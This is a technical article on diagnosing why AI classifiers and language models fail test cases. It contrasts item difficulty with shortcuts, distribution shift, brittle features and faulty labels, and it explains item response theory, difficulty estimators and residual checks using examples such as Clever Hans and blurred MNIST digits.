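# Was the test case hard, or did something else go wrong? Diagnosing the failures of AI systems

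## The question and the possible causes of a failure

Failure diagnosis in machine learning means finding out why an AI system got a test case wrong. Developers test their systems on benchmarks, which are collections of test cases with known answers, and usually report only the share of cases the system got right. They can't tell from that figure why the system failed the other cases, and what they should do next depends on the reason. To find it, researchers have borrowed methods from educational testing, statistics and computer security. In machine learning, most of these methods were first used on classifiers, which are programs that assign an image or a row of a table to one of several classes.

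ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has long been the standard test for image classifiers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every mistake that one highly accurate classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet test photographs. One photograph showed a hammer standing upright outdoors, which the classifier labeled "shovel".

Several explanations fit. The photograph may simply be hard. The classifier may have relied on the setting, since long-handled things that stand upright outdoors are mostly shovels. Outdoor hammers may be so rare in the training data that the classifier had almost nothing to learn from. A faint pattern in the pixels, invisible to a person, may have changed the answer. Or the picture may also contain a shovel that the answer key omits. Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training images closest to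 this one by the classifier's internal measurements. All ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and the test set contained no other hammer that was upright or even outdoors. They attributed the error to a misleading cue, though the same evidence also suggests that the scene was unfamiliar.

### Five causes and their remedies

An instance, or item, is one test case. Its difficulty is a number that is higher when a stated group of people or AI systems, called the reference population, is expected to do worse on it. A hard instance is one that most of the reference population would get wrong. For example, the same classifier mistook a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog that most people could not tell apart from it either. Confusions between closely similar classes made up 64% of the classifier's genuine errors. The remedy for failures caused by hardness is a more capable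 model.

A model that has learned a shortcut can score well without having learned the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains this with a classifier that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so the background predicts the label. The shape of the bird is a core feature, meaning that it bears on the right answer in any setting. The water is a spurious cue, which goes with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A model that relies on the water has learned a shortcut, and it will fail on a landbird photographed at a lake. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because it rewards correct labels however the model arrives at them, and the background is often easier to learn than the bird. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a more serious example from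 medicine, in which researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and some models detected COVID-19 just as well as before. The usual remedy is to rebalance the data. For the bird classifier, this means adding waterbirds on land and landbirds on water until the background no longer predicts the label.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is tested on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In subpopulation shift, the classes occur in different proportions, so that $p_{\text{train}}(y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y)$, where $y$ is the label. In mechanism shift, the inputs $x$ within a class look different, so that $p_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x \mid y)$. A driving system that was trained on the roads of one region and fails in another,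 an example from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has encountered a distribution shift. The remedy is to collect data from the new setting, since more of the old data may not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) recommends collecting data from more informative environments rather than just collecting more samples.

A brittle feature is a property that predicts the answer on ordinary data but can be reversed by a change too small to matter to a person. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes image classifiers whose accuracy sometimes surpasses that of people but collapses on images that look no different to a human observer. Looking through the photographs can reveal an irrelevant cue such as the water behind the bird, but not a brittle feature, which people cannot see.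 The standard remedy is robust training, in which the developer slightly alters training images in whatever way most disturbs the model and trains it to give the right answer anyway.

Finally, the item itself may be faulty, through a wrong answer key, missing information or a broken scoring rule. One ImageNet photograph is labelled "bee" but shows a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, so the classifier lost a point for answering "fly". Of the 676 apparent mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, 298 turned out to be correct answers, unclear cases or problems with the original label. In a much larger relabelling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the original labels in ImageNet's validation set were incorrect and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. The remedy is to correct the test, but some items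 can't be corrected because they are ambiguous inputs, which don't have a single right answer. For example, one photograph labelled "dough" shows an unbaked bagel, and informed people could defend either word.

A mistaken diagnosis can make the problem worse as well as waste effort. Suppose a model fails because it relies on a shortcut, but the developer thinks the test case was hard and trains a larger model on the same photographs. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models with more parameters than the data require are even more prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the few landbirds on water and keep using the background for everything else.

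### Difficulty as conformity

In 2022 Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, reduced this tangle to one question: was the instance hard, or did something else cause the failure? To answer it they needed a definition of difficulty that did not depend on the system under examination. Theirs is a number $\hbar(x)$ for each instance $x$ that falls as the expected performance $R$ of a customary system rises. A good measure makes the following as large as possible:

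$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i,\,x_j,\,m}\big[\hbar(x_i)<\hbar(x_j)\;\Rightarrow\;R(m,x_i)>R(m,x_j)\big]$$

In words: draw two instances at random, and draw a system $m$ at random from the reference population. If the measure rates the first instance as easier, the system should do better on it. (Taken as strict logic, the formula would give a perfect score to a measure that rated every instance the same, so it makes sense only for pairs that differ in difficulty.)

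When a system fails on an instance that is hard in this sense, it does what the population of systems would lead one to expect. A capable system that fails on an easy instance departs from that pattern, so its failure needs another explanation. "Hard" has to mean hard for a system of this ability, and item response theory, a branch of psychological testing, places difficulty and ability on a common scale. An instance can be easy or hard for the system, and the system can succeed or fail on it, which gives four cases.

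| | The system succeeds | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy instance** | Expected. A shortcut can still lie behind the answer. | Unexpected. Suspect a distribution shift, a brittle feature, a shortcut whose cue is missing or misleading, or a wrong answer key. |
| **Hard instance** | Unexpected. The system may be abler than its record suggests, or lucky, or right for the wrong reason. | Expected. Difficulty is enough to explain the failure, though it does not exclude other causes. |

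Success for the wrong reason is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) recounts that leading experts on animal behaviour vouched for him at first. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) then reported a series of simple controls. When Pfungst showed him numerals on placards, Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time if the questioner knew it and 8% of the time if nobody did. To test addition, Pfungst and the horse's owner each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when they knew the answer. When he wore large blinders, 89% of his answers were right if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not, which showed that he relied on visual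 cues. He started tapping when questioners bent slightly forward as they finished asking, and stopped when they jerked their heads up a little, without meaning to, as the taps reached the right number.

When Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, he was right 90 to 100% of the time in every series, whether he had to count balls, read words or pick out the note that spoiled a chord. A pupil who had really learned these things would have found some harder than others. Success that doesn't vary with difficulty is therefore a reason for suspicion, even before anyone has found the cue that explains it.

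The same thing has happened with image classifiers. Many of the horse pictures in Pascal VOC 2007, a photograph collection that *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined, carried a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that a classifier was using this watermark to identify horses. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the classifier's almost perfect accuracy did not reveal how it recognised them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that the problem is also widespread in models trained without labels, which developers use as the basis for many other systems.

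A horse picture is not a hard instance, so this success belongs in the top left cell of the table, where it attracts no attention. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rightly say that unexpected success on hard instances may signal a Clever Hans effect. But a shortcut that helps on easy instances shows up in a comparison of difficulty with outcome only if the system does better on them than its ability should allow, as in their experiment with watermarked digits.

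### Why the causes overlap

How hard a test case is depends on who is attempting it. Vasudevan and colleagues compared two classifiers with the best human labeller on 1,000 photographs. The human got 99.0% of the objects right but only 95.4% of the animals and other organisms, while the stronger classifier got 98.8% and 98.4%. The classifier's failure on a rare dog breed would therefore be expected if difficulty were judged by human performance, but odd if it were judged by the classifier's own.

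A further problem with using a population of AI systems is that they may share a fault. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which independently trained models made the same errors far more often than their accuracy alone would predict. If nearly every model in the population judges birds by the background, nearly all of them fail on the photograph of the landbird at the lake, and it counts as hard. Calling it a hard instance is true but explains little, because the shortcut made some instances easy and others hard. A wrong answer key can also make an instance count as hard, because the better systems all fail against it.

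Shift and difficulty can also occur together. If a hospital switches to a cheaper scanner that produces blurrier images, its diagnostic model receives images that are unlike its training data and that a radiologist would also find harder to read. Training the model on images from the new scanner would help with the unfamiliarity but would not restore detail that the scanner never recorded.

Shift and shortcut often cause a failure together. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* describes a pneumonia detector trained at a hospital that gave its higher-risk patients higher-resolution X-rays. The detector learned to use resolution as a sign of disease. This shortcut worked at the first hospital but failed at a second, where resolution was not associated with disease. Training on X-rays from the second hospital might fix the problem, as might training across several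 hospitals so that only anatomical signs remain useful.

Anyone who counts errors by cause needs a rule for errors with more than one possible cause. Peychev and colleagues built a program that automatically sorts the ImageNet errors of 962 models. It checks first whether the labels are at fault, then whether the model confused similar classes, then whether the object is an unusual example of its class, and finally whether a spurious correlation is to blame. An error that fits several categories goes into the least severe one. This convention is reasonable, but it makes the share of errors attributed to spurious correlations a minimum, and a different order would give a different share. For a single error, it seems more useful to ask which changes would have corrected the answer, and there may be more than one.

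### One failure and a fall in average accuracy

Explaining why a classifier missed one photograph is a different task from explaining why its accuracy fell from one test to the next. A model that answers 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones correctly scores 88% on a test with 80% easy items and 74% on a test with 40% easy items. Its accuracy at each level of difficulty is the same on both tests, so the 14-point fall comes entirely from the mix of items. Yet any particular error on the second test may come from a shortcut or a bad label. Conversely, retraining may fix the failures on landbirds at lakes but cause as many elsewhere, leaving the average unchanged.

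The cause of a drop in accuracy also affects how predictable the drop is. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data. The methods failed on test sets whose subgroups carried a strong spurious correlation, but not on subgroups without one.

A pooled score can be badly misleading about single cases. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined this problem in software agents, which are language models that repair faults in a code base over many steps. It tested programs that read an agent's unfinished run and predict whether it will fail. Such a predictor is usually scored by the chance that it rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. These predictors scored about 0.62, while a rating based only on how many other models had failed on the same issue scored 0.92. That rating is no better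 than guessing between two runs on the same issue, but 99.66% of the pairs compared runs on different issues, so knowing which issues were hard was nearly enough to score well.

A developer should stop or bring in a human if the issue is hard, switch to a stronger model if the model is weak, and try again if the run was bad. In a separate set of repeated runs with two older models, the difficulty of the issue accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and variation from one run to the next accounted for 42%. The same model often failed an issue once and solved it another time. The cause of a failure cannot be identified from one failed run, and public leaderboards usually have only one run per model on each issue.

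## Estimating difficulty from the results of many systems

Developers usually try many systems before they deploy one, and public leaderboards hold results for thousands more. Anyone with the individual answers can arrange them in a table with a row for each system and a column for each instance, writing 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They can then estimate difficulty from the table without looking at the photographs or questions. The individual answers can be hard to get, because most papers publish only totals.

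The simplest measure is average error, the share of systems that got an instance wrong. If there are $J$ systems, and $U_{ji}$ is the cell for system $j$ and instance $i$, then

$$\hbar_{\text{AvE}}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} U_{ji}$$

An instance that 30 out of 40 systems fail has an average error of 0.75, regardless of which 10 succeed. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), give the example of two instances that each have an average error of 0.9 because only 10% of classifiers get them right. On the first, success is unrelated to the classifiers' ability, while on the second, only the most competent classifiers succeed. Only the second is hard in the sense that a better system would solve it.

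One erratic system can also distort the measure. Suppose five systems attempt four instances. Systems A to D each solve every instance up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. System E solves only the instance that most of the others fail.

| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
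| System C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| System D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| System E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average error without E** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | |
| **Average error with E** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | |

Without E, average error rises in equal steps from the first instance to the fourth. Adding E makes instances 3 and 4 tie at 0.60, although of the other systems, both C and D solved instance 3 and only D, the best system, solved instance 4. One system like E hardly matters among hundreds, but a population often contains many variants of one program, and these can all be erratic at once.

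### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the instances and the ability of the systems at the same time. In its two-parameter version, the probability that system $j$ answers instance $i$ correctly is

$$P(U_{ji}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)\right)}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the system's ability, $b_i$ is the instance's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If $a_i$ is 1, a system one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a system two units above it has an 88% chance. If $a_i$ is 2, one unit is enough for 88%, so the instance separates abler from less able systems more sharply. (A negative $a_i$ means that better systems do worse, which can be a sign of a faulty item.) The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, sets $a_i$ to 1 for every instance. A three-parameter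 version adds the probability of guessing the answer, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

Only the answers are known at the start, so both the abilities and the instance parameters have to come from them. The usual procedure, Birnbaum's method, alternates between two steps:

1. Take a rough guess at each system's ability, such as its number of right answers, and treat it as known. For each instance, find the $a_i$ and $b_i$ that make its column of answers most probable.
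2. Treat those values as known, and find the ability that makes each system's row of answers most probable. Then return to step 1 with the new abilities, and continue until the values stop changing.

Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the software also has to fix the zero of the scale, usually at the average ability. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that averages over each system's possible abilities while estimating the difficulties, rather than using a single value for each system.

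The first step for the small table uses the number of right answers as the guess at ability. The systems with 3 and 4 right answers solved instance 3, and those with 1 and 2 failed it. The best-fitting curve therefore jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between 2 and 3, which puts the difficulty at about 2.5. One system with 4 right answers and one with only 1 solved instance 4, so its best-fitting curve is shallow. Its discrimination is about 0.37, and the curve reaches 50% at an ability of about 3.3. Instance 4 is therefore no longer tied with instance 3 and again counts as the harder one.

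The second step would then rank E below A, although each has one right answer. The two-parameter model weights each right answer by the instance's discrimination, and E's only success was on the least discriminating instance. With five systems, repeating the steps would never make the values settle. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 10 to 20 responses per instance.

The one-parameter version does not break the tie. It chooses each difficulty so that the expected number of right answers equals the actual number:

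$$\sum_{j}\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\theta_j-b_i)\right)} = \sum_{j} U_{ji}$$

The left-hand side is the same function of $b_i$ for every instance, and it falls as $b_i$ rises. Two instances with the same number of right answers therefore get the same difficulty, whichever systems gave those answers. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, point out that for a fixed set of systems, one-parameter difficulty always rises as mean accuracy falls. If every system has a result for every instance, one-parameter difficulty therefore ranks instances exactly as average error does.

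In practice, even the two-parameter model ranks items in nearly the same order as average error does. Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks*, fitted the one- and two-parameter models to the answers of 91 image classifiers on ImageNet. The rank correlation between an image's estimated difficulty and the share of classifiers that got it right was −0.96 with one parameter and −0.91 with two, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

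This weakens one argument for the method. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues present item response theory as the solution to erratic systems because it gives more weight to systems that succeed on easy instances and fail on hard ones. But on a complete table, only the two-parameter version does this, and they recommend the one-parameter version.

The one-parameter version still has two advantages over average error. It handles gaps in the table, since a wrong answer from a weak system suggests less difficulty than one from a strong system when the two attempted different instances. More importantly, it puts difficulty and ability on a common scale, even for a system outside the population. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) holds the instance parameters fixed and finds the ability that best fits a language model's answers.

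### Predicting difficulty from content

A new instance has no column in the table, and to fill one in, a developer would have to run every system in the population again, some of which may be slow or no longer available. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues avoid this with a difficulty estimator, a model that predicts $b$ from the content of the instance. They first fit the one-parameter model to the table to get a difficulty for every old instance, then train an ordinary regression model on the content and difficulty of those instances. For a new instance, the estimator takes only the photograph, text or row of measurements as input, so no other system has to run.

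They tried this on 18 benchmarks, including medical diagnosis, handwritten digits, small photographs, film reviews and theorem proving. Each benchmark had between 345 and 70,000 instances, and the number of systems ranged from 10 for one collection of film reviews to 2,310 for a collection of outdoor image segments. Where the original results were not simply right or wrong, they counted a system as successful if it did better than the median for that instance.

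Twelve of the benchmarks describe each instance by a short list of measurements. On these, random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) gave the best predictions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on unseen instances averaged 0.79. It was 0.65 when the same method was trained to predict average error instead, and 0.76 for two-parameter difficulty.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.65 means that one-parameter difficulty was easier to predict than average error, not that it measured difficulty better. Since the two measures put the instances in almost the same order, the difference probably comes from the scale. Average error squeezes the easiest instances together just above 0, whereas the logistic formula spreads them out, which gives the regression model more to learn from. One benchmark of handwritten digits, where the correlations were 0.65 and −0.02,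 also accounts for about a third of the gap. The difference was 0.07 on seven of the other eleven benchmarks.

Diagnosis also requires more than a good rank correlation. The predicted difficulty itself must be about right, because we judge whether a system should have solved an instance by subtracting the instance's difficulty from the system's ability. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also report the typical size of the errors, divided by the spread of the difficulties. An estimator that always predicted the average would score 1. The random forests scored between 0.50 and 0.94. The 0.94 was for a benchmark on liver disorders where the rank correlation was 0.89, so the estimator ordered the patients well, but its predictions were hardly closer to the actual difficulties than the average was.

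For images, the estimator was a neural network that read the pixels. It did very well, with rank correlations of 0.91 on handwritten digits, 0.96 on pictures of clothing and 0.83 on photographs of faces. But the method practically failed on three benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and IMDb and SST-2, two collections of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. No estimator reached a rank correlation above 0.18 on any of them, and the errors were 1.5 to 2 times the spread of the difficulties, much worse than always guessing the average.

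The film-review datasets each had fewer than 900 instances and only 10 or 12 systems, so a shortage of data may explain those two failures, but not the one on CIFAR-10, which had 60,000 instances and 156 systems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried three different networks on CIFAR-10 and found no easy explanation. Ramachandran and colleagues likewise describe difficulty estimates based on content as poor on complex datasets such as ImageNet, the kind of photograph collection that raises many questions about shortcuts.

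One possible reason is that predicting difficulty is a different task from solving the instance. On a benchmark of printed letters, one measurement of the letter's edges was more than twice as important as any other for predicting difficulty, while several measurements mattered about equally for recognising the letter. Similarly, the pose of a face might make a photograph harder to recognise without helping to identify the person.

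### Estimators for language models and agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models, mainly because testing them is expensive. Truong and colleagues used the results of 172 language models on about 217,000 questions from 22 datasets. They ran each question through a language model, took 4,096 numbers from its internal state, and predicted the question's difficulty as a weighted sum of those numbers. The predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers themselves, including on data held out from training.

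Cui and colleagues compared the predictions with the difficulties directly, with less encouraging results. They used several thousand language models' answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), logic puzzles (part of the BBH benchmark) and sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve (WinoGrande). They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in difficulty that the predictions explain. On unseen questions, the best single predictor reached 0.37 for the mathematics problems, 0.65 for the logic puzzles and 0.09 for WinoGrande.

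Their own predictor has the advantage of using explanations that a person can read. A language model compares hard and easy questions and proposes explanations for the difference, such as "requires multistep bookkeeping". A second model marks which explanations apply to each question, and a regression predicts difficulty from these marks. Adding the marks to a conventional text-based predictor raised $R^2$ on the mathematics problems from 0.36 to 0.47. The explanations also seem to describe real causes of difficulty. When Cui and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems to make them easier in the way an explanation suggested, the average accuracy of 17 models rose from 26% to 58%. Rewriting problems to make them harder lowered it from 45% to 30%.

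An $R^2$ of 0.37 is not much use for diagnosing a single failure, though. The predictor's typical error was 1.44 units on the ability scale. If a system's true chance of answering a question correctly is 50%, an error of that size would put the estimate at 81% or 19%, so the same failure could look surprising or expected. Estimates for a large group of questions are more reliable, as long as the errors do not all go in the same direction.

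The difficulty of a software agent's task depends on the code base and the tests as well as the description. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used all three, along with a correct solution, to predict the difficulty of tasks in four coding benchmarks. They scored the predictions on the same scale as Shi and Assunção, where guessing scores 0.5.

| | Agent's average success rate only | Predicted task difficulty | Difficulty from actual results |
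|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from a familiar benchmark | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Tasks from an entirely new benchmark | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.91 |

The last column is a ceiling for the other predictions because its model was fitted to all the results, including those it was asked to predict. Predicted difficulty closes roughly a third to a half of the gap between knowing only how good the agent is and knowing everyone's results on the task. Part of that improvement depends on having the solution and the tests, which a developer has for a benchmark but not for a user's request. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in Python projects, a predictor using the description alone scored 0.79, while the same kind of predictor using all four sources scored 0.85.

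Two further papers pursue the same goal. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts the difficulty of agent tasks from information available before any agent runs. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) uses only fixed measurements of the code, such as how widely the necessary change is spread across files. Anyone can compute these without running a language model and get the same result every time.

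### When the whole population shares a shortcut

A photograph of a landbird at a lake counts as hard if most of the classifiers tested identify birds by the background. Suppose 90 out of 100 classifiers fail on the photograph because of this shortcut and the other 10 succeed. If all of them have an ability near 0, the one-parameter model gives the photograph a difficulty of about 2.2. A developer then examines another classifier of average ability that also relies on the background. The model gives it a 10% chance of classifying the photograph correctly, so its failure looks normal. The difficulty estimate already includes the effect of the shortcut, so it hides the defect the developer is looking for.

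A difficulty estimator makes this worse by passing the defect on to new photographs. It learns from the table that landbirds near water are hard, then rates every such photograph as hard, even though the bird is easy to see.

The two-parameter version does not prevent this problem, because it gives weight to systems that conform to the general pattern. In the small table above, E looked erratic because it solved the one instance that most of the others failed, but it might have been the only system that did not use the shortcut. Nobody could tell from the 0s and 1s. If the classifiers that ignore the background do worse on ordinary photographs, where the background helps, the landbird at the lake might even get a negative discrimination and be mistaken for a faulty item.

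Distribution shift causes the same problem. Truong and colleagues found that a single ability per language model explained its answers across all 22 datasets fairly well, and that they could predict this ability from the amount of computation used to train the model. They suggest, but did not test, that ability might measure how well a model fits the internet text it was trained on, and that difficulty might measure how far a question is from that text. If they are right, "hard" partly means "unfamiliar to all of these models", so a high difficulty does not rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of a failure.

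The objection applies only to defects that are widespread in the population. If only one classifier relies on a watermark, the others will solve the pictures that lack it, so those pictures will count as easy and the classifier's failures on them will stand out. Making the population more diverse can therefore help. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues used 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees, neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods. This variety helps against defects that belong to one kind of algorithm, but all 128 classifiers learned from the same data, so any of them could use a background that predicts the label. Exposing a shortcut in the data requires adding systems trained on different data, such as photographs in which the background has been balanced. A developer could then estimate difficulty separately for the systems trained on each dataset and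 look for instances that are hard for only one group.

Another reply is to give up the idea of a single ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on finding out what a test measures, describes a model in which each system has several abilities and each instance draws on them to different degrees:

$$P(U_{ji}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\theta_j \cdot v_i + z_i)\right)}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is a list of abilities, $v_i$ is a list of weights showing how much the instance depends on each ability, and $z_i$ is how easy the instance is overall. To choose the number of abilities, the chapter recommends comparing the patterns in the table with those in random data of the same size, and keeping one ability for each pattern that is stronger than chance. In the bird example, one ability might be recognising shapes and another recognising backgrounds. The first would help a system classify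 the landbird at the lake correctly, while the second would make an error more likely. The method works only if the systems differ. If all 100 classifiers use the background, a second ability can't be inferred from their answers.

The abilities also do not always correspond to anything useful. Rodriguez, Htut and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Examples in Multi-Dataset NLP Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a model with five dimensions to the answers of seven systems on five collections of reviews. They expected reviews from the same collection to have similar difficulties, but the reviews grouped by their correct label (positive, neutral or negative) instead. Seven systems are very few for five dimensions, and one of them answered "positive" every time, which alone would tend to separate the positive reviews from the rest. Still, the result shows that extra dimensions can reflect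 how the systems tend to answer rather than the skills that the instances require.

The remaining option is to define difficulty by how people do, since people would have no trouble with a landbird at a lake. This kind of difficulty can also be predicted from a question's content. *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments* (Peters, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of human examinations and found correlations as high as 0.87 between predicted and actual difficulty. But people and language models find different questions hard. On WinoGrande, human judgements of which of two questions is harder match the models' results only 73% of the time, so a question that is easy for people may still be hard for every language model, with or without a shortcut.

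## Checking whether a failure is what difficulty predicts

When difficulty and ability are on the same scale, a developer can calculate how many errors to expect from a system on a batch of instances and compare that with the number it made. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the two differ significantly. They don't specify how large the difference has to be, but a developer can set a threshold using ordinary statistics.

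### Expected and observed errors

The developer first needs the difficulty $b_i$ of each instance in the batch, either from the results of many systems or from a difficulty estimator. The system's ability $\theta$ should come from its answers to other instances. The one-parameter response formula then gives the chance $p_i$ of a right answer on each instance, and the expected number of errors is

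$$\sum_i (1-p_i)$$

If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors is $\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$.

Suppose a system of ability 1 attempts 50 instances of difficulty −2. Its chance of success on each is 95.3%, so it should make about 2.4 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.5. It would make seven or more by chance less than 1% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If it makes 20, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a trillion. Wrong difficulty estimates could still explain the result, but they would have to be very wrong. A system of ability 1 averages 20 errors in 50 when the difficulty is about 0.6, so the estimates would have to be about 2.6 units too low across the whole batch.

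A single failure is much weaker evidence. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, score each answer by its standardised residual,

$$r = \frac{y-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (They also add a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) In the example, a right answer has a residual of 0.2 and a wrong one −4.5. The second figure looks dramatic, but a healthy system would produce one about once in every 21 answers. Residuals are good for choosing which failures to look at first, and batches are better for deciding whether anything is wrong.

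Li and colleagues tested their residuals on the answers of 18 language models to questions in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. They planted anomalies by changing some wrong answers to right ones, as might happen if test questions had leaked into a model's training data. When they calculated the expected chances of success from the unaltered answers, the residuals identified the planted successes almost perfectly, scoring above 0.995 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Detection was worse when they estimated abilities and difficulties from the altered answers, because the estimates partly adjusted to the planted successes. A developer should therefore keep a suspicious batch of answers out of the data used to estimate ability.

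The near-perfect score overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues planted their anomalies where weak models had failed hard questions, which is where a success is most surprising. Their predicted chances of success also differed from the actual success rates by 4 to 7 percentage points on average. In a batch of several thousand answers, a gap of that size would set off an alarm that allowed only for chance. With large batches, the developer should also require the gap to be larger than the usual prediction error.

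A related check looks at a system's whole set of answers. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied one to language models answering medical licensing questions. Its statistic, $Z_h$, measures how probable a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is, compared with the patterns its ability would normally produce. A model that misses easy questions and solves hard ones gets a low value, even if its total score is ordinary. Weak models fell below the usual cut-off of −1.96 more often than strong ones, but some models at every level of accuracy did, so the problem could not have been found from their scores alone.

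### An experiment with altered digits

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried the comparison on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They set aside 1,000 images at random and trained a classifier on part of the rest. They made several altered versions of the 1,000 images. One version was adversarial, with the images changed to mislead the classifier. Another had a watermark that revealed the class, and three more had the digits blurred to different degrees. Their difficulty estimator rated every version.

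The last column below applies their formula to the mean difficulty of each batch, using the ability value that fits the classifier's result on the original digits. Their paper does not include this column.

| Version of the 1,000 digits | Mean estimated difficulty | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.07 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Adversarial | −2.77 | 100% | 3 |
| Watermarked | −3.09 | 0% | 2 |
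| Light blur | −3.05 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Medium blur | −2.75 | 17% | 3 |
| Heavy blur | −2.45 | 76.5% | 4 |

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that comparing difficulty with the classifier's results exposes the adversarial and watermarked digits, because the results changed while the difficulty hardly did. They argue that difficulty and error rose together with blur, as expected, so difficulty predicts those errors.

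They are right about the adversarial digits. The classifier should have made about three errors and made 1,000. But the same calculation does not support their reading of the blur. An error rate of 0.2% at a difficulty of −3.07 implies an ability of about 3.14, since

$$\theta = -3.07 + \ln\frac{0.998}{0.002} \approx 3.14$$

A classifier of that ability should fail on about 0.4% of instances with a difficulty of −2.45, but it failed on 76.5% of the heavily blurred digits. By the formula, an error rate that high requires a difficulty of about 4.3, which would be a rise of 7.4 units. The estimate rose by only 0.6. The medium blur raises the same doubt without the formula. Its estimated difficulty (−2.75) is almost the same as that of the adversarial digits (−2.77), so if the rise in difficulty is too small to explain the errors on the adversarial digits, it is also too small to explain the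 errors on the medium-blurred ones.

Variation in difficulty between digits can't explain the error rate. The batch mean of −2.45 hides that variation, and some digits may be much harder. But the estimator learned from difficulties between −6 and 6, and no mixture of values in that range with a mean of −2.45 would bring the expected error rate above about 28%.

No single curve fits both the ordinary digits and the blurred ones, even if the formula's discrimination is allowed to differ from the assumed value of 1. With a discrimination of about 12, the same difficulties would reproduce the error rates for both the original and the heavily blurred digits, but the classifier would then fail most digits harder than about −2.5. The difficulties of ordinary MNIST digits have a mean of about −3.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, so if they are roughly normally distributed, more than a quarter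 of these digits are harder than that. The classifier failed 0.2% of the ordinary digits. An estimated difficulty of −2.45 must therefore mean something different for a blurred digit than for a sharp one.

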